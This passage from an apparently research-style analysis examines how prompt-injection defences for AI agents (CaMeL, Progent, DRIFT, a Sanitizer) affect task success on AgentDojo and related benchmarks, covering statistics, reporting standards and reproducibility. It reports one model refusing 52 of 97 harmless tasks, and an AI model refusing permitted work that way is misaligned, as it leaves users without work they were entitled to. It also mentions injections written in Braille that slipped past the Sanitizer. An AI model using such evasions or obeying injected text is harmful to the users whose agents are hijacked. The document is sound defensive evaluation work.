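With these shares, Mustahsan and colleagues' formula gives an interval of ±7.1 points for similar tasks, compared with ±2.8 for these 97. A single sweep would have given ±8.1 for similar tasks and unlimited sweeps would give ±6.8, so the four extra sweeps made the result only slightly more informative about other tasks.

Mustahsan and colleagues also give a simpler formula that treats every run as independent, even repeats of the same task. For five sweeps it gives ±3.6 points, about half as wide as the interval needed for a claim about similar tasks.

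The published averages also can't show whether the tool filter's loss of about six tasks would carry over to similar tasks. If the filter consistently lost six tasks and gained none, the interval for similar tasks would be about ±4.8 points, and the loss would probably carry over. If it consistently lost 12 and gained 6, the interval would be ±8.5 points and would include zero. Both cases produce the same averages, so distinguishing them requires results for each task.

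Five sweeps are also too few to estimate the variation reliably. With the repeated request, the undefended agent's standard deviation was only 0.41 points. Given that figure and the average of 83.7%, four sweeps must have solved 81 tasks and one must have solved 82. The agent under the provenance policy, without the repeated request, had a standard deviation of 3.49 points. Some configurations may be more stable than others, but another five sweeps could easily produce different standard deviations, so the 70% and 30% shares are approximate too.

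### A minimum reporting standard

A paper that reports utility retention should include:

- The number of user tasks, attacker goals and runs per task, with the number of successes for the secure agent and the baseline.
- The result of every run, listed by task, so that others can make paired comparisons or leave out a suite.
- The paired difference in percentage points with a 95% interval, and retention with its own interval.
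- The standard deviation between complete runs, and whether it is the population or the sample version.
- For attacked runs, an interval that keeps all runs of the same user task together, and a count of successful attacks for each attacker goal.
- A statement of whether each interval covers only these tasks or similar ones as well.
- Every completed sweep, including the poor ones. If a team tries ten prompts and reports the best run, part of the score is luck, and no interval calculated afterwards corrects for that.

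Most of these items cost nothing extra, because the software has to record each result anyway in order to calculate the average.

### How many tasks and runs would detect a 5-point loss?

Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of five points at the usual 5% significance level. The number of runs or tasks it needs depends on the claim it wants to make.

For a claim about the same 97 tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues give this formula for the number of runs per agent:

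runs = 2 × (2.80 × σ ÷ Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the loss to detect. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detection. With the variation measured for the undefended agent and the tool filter, the comparison takes four runs per agent, or five after allowing for uncertainty in the standard deviations. If both agents varied as much as the one under the provenance policy, it would take about eleven.

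For a claim about similar tasks, the team needs more tasks. If each agent runs each task once, the calculation is:

tasks = 7.85 × (*D* − Δ²) ÷ Δ²

The 7.85 is the square of the unrounded 2.80, and *D* is the share of tasks on which exactly one of the two agents succeeds. In the paired example above, *D* is 18 ÷ 97, or 18.6%. Detecting a five-point loss then takes 7.85 × (0.186 − 0.0025) ÷ 0.0025, or about 575 tasks. Other values of *D* give (all arithmetic):

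| Share of tasks with different results | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 5% (the secure agent only loses tasks) | about 150 |
| 10% | about 310 |
| 18.6% | about 575 |
| 30% | about 930 |

AgentDojo has too few tasks in every case. With 97 tasks and the example's level of disagreement, a single run per task would reliably detect only losses of about 12 points or more.

Repeating each task helps up to a point, because some of the disagreement between the agents comes from run-to-run variation. If that variation matched the figures for the undefended agent and the tool filter, five runs per task would reduce the number of tasks needed from 575 to about 280. Even unlimited runs would only reduce it to about 200. Five runs per task would use more computing time, with about 2,800 runs in total instead of 1,150, but it may take less work overall because someone has to write each new task and a program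 to check it. Combining AgentDojo with the 60 tasks in AgentDyn would give 157 tasks, which is enough only if the secure agent fails some tasks that the other agent completes and never completes one that the other agent fails.

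## Do the figures repeat when other teams run or copy them?

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, while a table from October 2025 gives 54% and a comparison from 2026 gives 30%. All three figures could be correct because they come from different tests.

### Running, rebuilding and copying

Researchers who want to compare their agent with someone else's can run the original code, write their own version of the idea, or copy the published score.

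Running the original code is the closest check, but the conditions around it can still change. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDyn's tasks and names the exact version of the code. It changed only the model's name, so that requests would go through OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models. The paper also sets the same limit of 16 calls for all agents. Progent uses some of its calls to write its policy, so it has fewer left for the task. For another benchmark, the researchers left CaMeL out because their test software would have replaced the core of its defence.

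Rebuilding an idea tests whether it works outside its original software, but the new version may lack an important part of the original. The FIDES-style policy in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* ran without FIDES's hidden variables and scored almost 20 points lower than FIDES.

Copying a score tests nothing. It also tends to separate the score from the undefended agent that the original team measured alongside it.

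### One table with three kinds of margin

*Indirect Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by ServiceNow and several research institutes, uses published scores for some defences because the researchers could not completely reproduce them. Its main AgentDojo table compares the Sanitizer, a filter that rewrites tool results, with earlier defences on GPT-4o. Asterisks mark CaMeL, PromptArmor and two versions of MELON, a defence that re-executes the agent's run, as "non-replicable baselines". The footnote to the asterisks doesn't give any scores from the researchers' own attempts, so readers can't tell whether the code failed to run or produced different results.

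Four other defences have no asterisk, but their figures also match numbers that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. The scores themselves show where they came from, because each fits a whole number of successes out of a particular total (all arithmetic):

| Defence | Benign utility in the table | What the score fits | What the ± fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 ± 5.3 | Average of four suites | Variation over three runs |
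| Repeated request | 85.5 ± 2.8 | 538 of 629 | 95% interval for 629 pairs |
| Tool filter | 73.1 ± 3.5 | 460 of 629 | 95% interval for 629 pairs |
| MELON | 68.0 | 66 of 97 | None given |
| MELON-Aug | 76.3 | 74 of 97 | None given |
| CaMeL | 53.6 ± 9.9 | 52 of 97 | 95% interval for 97 tasks |
| Sanitizer | 74.1 ± 5.8 | Not recoverable | Probably variation over three runs |

The tool filter and CaMeL faced the same 97 user tasks. The tool filter's score looks much more precise because Debenedetti and colleagues calculated their intervals as if each of the 629 pairs were a separate test, even for runs without attacks. With 97 tasks, the interval would be ±8.8 points instead of ±3.5 for the tool filter, and ±7.0 instead of ±2.8 for the repeated request.

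The ± beside the undefended agent's score is instead an average of the four suites' standard deviations. The detailed results give a score and a margin for each suite, and the four margins average 5.33, exactly the figure in the main table. In travel, for example, the score is 75.0 ± 5.0, which fits the mean and standard deviation of three runs that solved 14, 15 and 16 of the 20 tasks. The averaged figure is neither a measure of how much the overall score varies nor a 95% interval. If the suites vary independently, the overall score has a standard deviation of only about 2.7 points.

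Copying has also carried over or introduced errors. In the first version of Debenedetti and colleagues' paper, the repeated request and the tool filter have the same benign score, 73.13%. The final version gives the repeated request 85.53%, so a paper that quoted the first version would understate the score by about 12 points. The ServiceNow table lists 71.66% for spotlighting, which puts special characters around tool results. No whole number out of 629 gives that percentage, but the first AgentDojo paper has 72.66%, or 457 out of 629, so the ServiceNow figure is probably a typo.

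### A copied score beside a new baseline

The mixture matters most in the table's first row. The undefended agent's benign score of 83.0% comes from the researchers' own runs on the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o. Debenedetti and colleagues measured 69.0% for an undefended GPT-4o, probably the May snapshot that their sample code names. Changing the baseline changes what the tool filter appears to do (arithmetic):

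| Tool filter's 73.1% compared with | Difference | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| The undefended agent from its own test | +4.1 points | 106% |
| The undefended agent in the new table | −9.9 points | 88% |

The tool filter may well lower usefulness on the August snapshot, since *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* measured a 6.6-point loss there. But the ServiceNow table can't show that, because it subtracts one model's score from another's.

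The table's 50.0% for the undefended agent's utility under attack is Debenedetti and colleagues' figure, but the ±2.59 next to it matches the ServiceNow team's own runs under a different attack. The Sanitizer's 69.2% is 19 points above that baseline. In the paper's detailed results, where both agents use the same model snapshot and face the same attack, the gain is 7 points. The two comparisons use different attacks, so the model may not account for the whole difference between the gains.

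### Does the Sanitizer beat CaMeL?

*Indirect Prompt Injections* claims that the Sanitizer matches CaMeL's attack success rate while "maintaining much higher utility". In the main table, the Sanitizer leads by 20.5 points in benign utility. That lead shrinks to 14.1 points with the Sanitizer's score from the detailed results, 67.7%, and to 12.7 points if every task counts equally, as in CaMeL's 52 out of 97 (arithmetic).

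If the two scores are independent, the uncertainty around that last difference is roughly ±13 points when generalizing to similar tasks. A task-by-task comparison would probably be more precise, but it requires CaMeL's result on each task.

The table also has no undefended score from CaMeL's own test. If the undefended agent in that test solved 69% of the tasks, as Debenedetti and colleagues' agent did, CaMeL retained 78% of that agent's usefulness. If it solved 83%, CaMeL retained 65%. The Sanitizer retains 82% or 89%, depending on which of its two scores is right, so its lead over CaMeL could be from about 4 to 25 points.

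The Sanitizer could plausibly be more useful because it leaves the agent's loop intact, so the agent can still read each result before choosing its next action. CaMeL, by contrast, makes its main model write a complete Python program from the user's request before any untrusted data arrives. A second model processes the data, and the software runs the program and enforces any policies.

That extra restriction also gives CaMeL a stronger guarantee. Injected text can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new action. The Sanitizer is a language model that has to recognise each attack, and the ServiceNow researchers themselves got past it on one travel task by writing the injection in Braille characters. The two defences therefore aren't equally secure even if both allow zero successful attacks on AgentDojo, and any lead the Sanitizer has in usefulness would partly reflect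 its weaker protection.

### CaMeL in other teams' tests

Teams that ran CaMeL themselves mostly got lower scores than the 77% and 54% that other papers have copied. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing secure agent, ran CaMeL's released code through adapters that connect it to AgentDojo. CaMeL solved 29 of the 97 tasks (30%) without attacks and 195 of the 629 attacked pairs (31%). SecureClaw solved 59 of the tasks and 356 of the pairs. The researchers call these "adapted full runs" because the systems have different interfaces. An adapter can itself lower a score, for example by leaving out information the original agent received. The comparison table also doesn't name the model, so readers can't tell how much of the drop from 54% comes from CaMeL's design.

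*AutoDojo* does include an undefended agent. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, the undefended agent solved 63.2% of tasks and CaMeL solved 28.1%, or 44% as many. These percentages match 36 and 16 of the 57 tasks outside the workspace suite, which suggests that suite was left out. The choice of suites probably explains part of CaMeL's loss. By Costa and colleagues' classification, the 57 tasks include 18 of AgentDojo's 20 data-dependent ones, and CaMeL is least suited to these because it writes its program in advance.

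CaMeL with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved none of the 60 tasks in *AgentDyn*, all of which require the agent to revise its plan. Readers could not predict this failure from a copied AgentDojo score.

### One design on five models

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how CaMeL's usefulness depends on the model. The team split the tools in each AgentDojo suite among two to four specialised agents and added an orchestrator agent that receives the user's request and delegates parts of it. In the workspace suite, for example, one agent handles email, another the calendar and a third the files.

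Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the agents without CaMeL, then with each agent running its own copy ("individual CaMeL"). They also tested a new version, multi-CaMeL, which passes untrusted data between agents in a separate channel so that no agent mistakes it for an instruction. Without attacks, the 97 tasks gave these results (retention is arithmetic):

| Model | No CaMeL | Individual CaMeL | Retained | Multi-CaMeL | Retained |
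|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 85% | 66.0% | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 78% | 52.6% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 55% | 26.8% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 49% | 24.7% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 48% | 7.2% | 26% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 are 8 points apart without CaMeL but 35 points apart with it. CaMeL's score on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict its score on another, even if the two models do about equally well without it. Writing a correct program before seeing any data seems to be much harder for a model than working step by step.

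The two newest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, retain the most usefulness, which supports the view that better models lose less when working with hidden data. But all the agents ran without security policies, because Peters-Gill and colleagues didn't want the results to depend on an arbitrary choice of rules. The losses therefore come from the fixed program and the handling of data, and don't include any usefulness that would be lost when a policy blocks an action.

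These scores don't replicate the original CaMeL test, because that test used a single agent instead of dividing the tools among several. The division hardly changed the average score of unprotected agents across the five models, which was 71.0% on the original benchmark and 71.7% on the divided one. No such comparison exists for agents with CaMeL, and the division may lower their scores more, since each agent has to write its own program in advance. Multi-CaMeL also lacks the original's retry loop, which lets the model try again when a program fails. The study isn't fully independent, because Ilia Shumailov co-wrote both this study and the CaMeL paper.

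Fable 5 with individual CaMeL scores 53.6% ± 9.9 (52 out of 97), the same as CaMeL in the ServiceNow table. The match is a coincidence, since the two results come from different models and different software.

Fable 5's score also depends on whether refused tasks are counted. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. Of the other 45, it solved 41 without CaMeL and 38 with individual CaMeL, so excluding the refused tasks raises its retention from 78% to 93%.

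However, Fable 5 solved 67 tasks without CaMeL, so it must have solved 26 of the 52 excluded tasks. With individual CaMeL, it solved 14 of them (both figures are calculated by subtraction). The refusals therefore can't all come from the run without CaMeL, and the list may combine refusals from several configurations. Excluding these tasks reduces CaMeL's loss from 15 tasks to 3. If CaMeL's prompts made the model refuse more often, the tasks lost that way should count in its score.

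### Progent and DRIFT

Progent's retention repeats better than CaMeL's. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports 96% retention with GPT-4o. In *AutoDojo*, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 57.9% of tasks with Progent and 63.2% without it, a retention of 92%. That loss is 3 tasks out of 57, so the gap between the two retention figures may be due to chance. Both results fit Shi and colleagues' own finding that their agent kept its usefulness with Progent.

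Progent's absolute scores vary much more. It solved 60.8% of AgentDojo's tasks in *SecureClaw*'s adapted run, the same share as SecureClaw itself, and 13.3% of *AgentDyn*'s tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which presents another competing defence, reports 93.7% utility for Progent on a test set drawn from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and 69.2% on the paper's own benchmark.

*Agent-Sentry* attributes the lower figure to a limitation of defences that permit only listed actions. That may be right, but the researchers had to decide how to write and update Progent's policies for the test, so Progent's score partly reflects their choices. The paper's own benchmark also uses recorded runs, in which an agent can't try something else after a call is blocked. CaMeL can't work with such recordings, so *Agent-Sentry* tested it only on the other set.

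*DRIFT* (2025) presents a defence that derives rules from the user's request, removes instructions it finds in retrieved content, and checks later actions against the rules. The paper plots its AgentDojo comparison with CaMeL and Progent for GPT-4o-mini, a small model. *AutoDojo* tested DRIFT with the same model on three of the four AgentDojo suites, 57 tasks in total, and found 26.3% benign utility. The closest check of the original result would compare both papers' scores on those 57 tasks, since an average over all four suites includes other tasks. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, DRIFT solved 66.7% of the tasks in *AutoDojo*, two more than the undefended agent, so a DRIFT score is hard to interpret without the model's name.

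The order of the three defences is more stable than their scores. These are their benign utilities in two tests that include all of them:

| Test | DRIFT | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoDojo*, three AgentDojo suites, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.7% | 57.9% | 28.1% |
| *AgentDyn*, 60 tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3% | 13.3% | 0% |

*SecureClaw* also found Progent more useful than CaMeL. But the usefulness ranking partly reflects a trade-off with security. In the *AutoDojo* test, the benchmark's standard attacks succeeded in 3.9% of cases against DRIFT, 1.5% against Progent and 0.3% against CaMeL.

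### What another team needs for a rerun

A team that wants others to be able to check its usefulness score should release:

- The code in a fixed version, with a list of any later changes. *Evolution Under Fire* does this for CaMeL in one sentence.
- All policies, labels, prompts and tool descriptions. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add the format of each tool's output to its description, as the original CaMeL team had done. Without it, the model has to write code to read a result whose structure it doesn't know, and CaMeL scores poorly for a reason that is easy to fix.
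- The exact model snapshot, the company that served it, and settings such as the limit on calls and the number of retries.
- The benchmark version and the list of tasks, including any the team corrected or left out.
- The result of every task in every run, for both the secure agent and the undefended one.

Peters-Gill and colleagues released their code but warn that exact reproduction may depend on continued access to the same model versions, which they reached through OpenRouter. If a company withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the test on it, but other researchers can still analyse the stored results for each task. If the test were also run on an open model, which anyone can download and keep, later teams could repeat that run in full.

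Cost is seldom a good reason to copy an undefended agent's score instead of rerunning the test. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks on GPT-4o cost about US$4, and the 629 pairings of a task with an attack about US$35. A secure agent may need more calls and much more work to set up, so copying its score is easier to excuse. A table that includes such a score should mark it as copied and show the undefended score from the same original test beside it. A team that fails to reproduce a result should publish the score it got and the versions it used, so that others can look for the cause.
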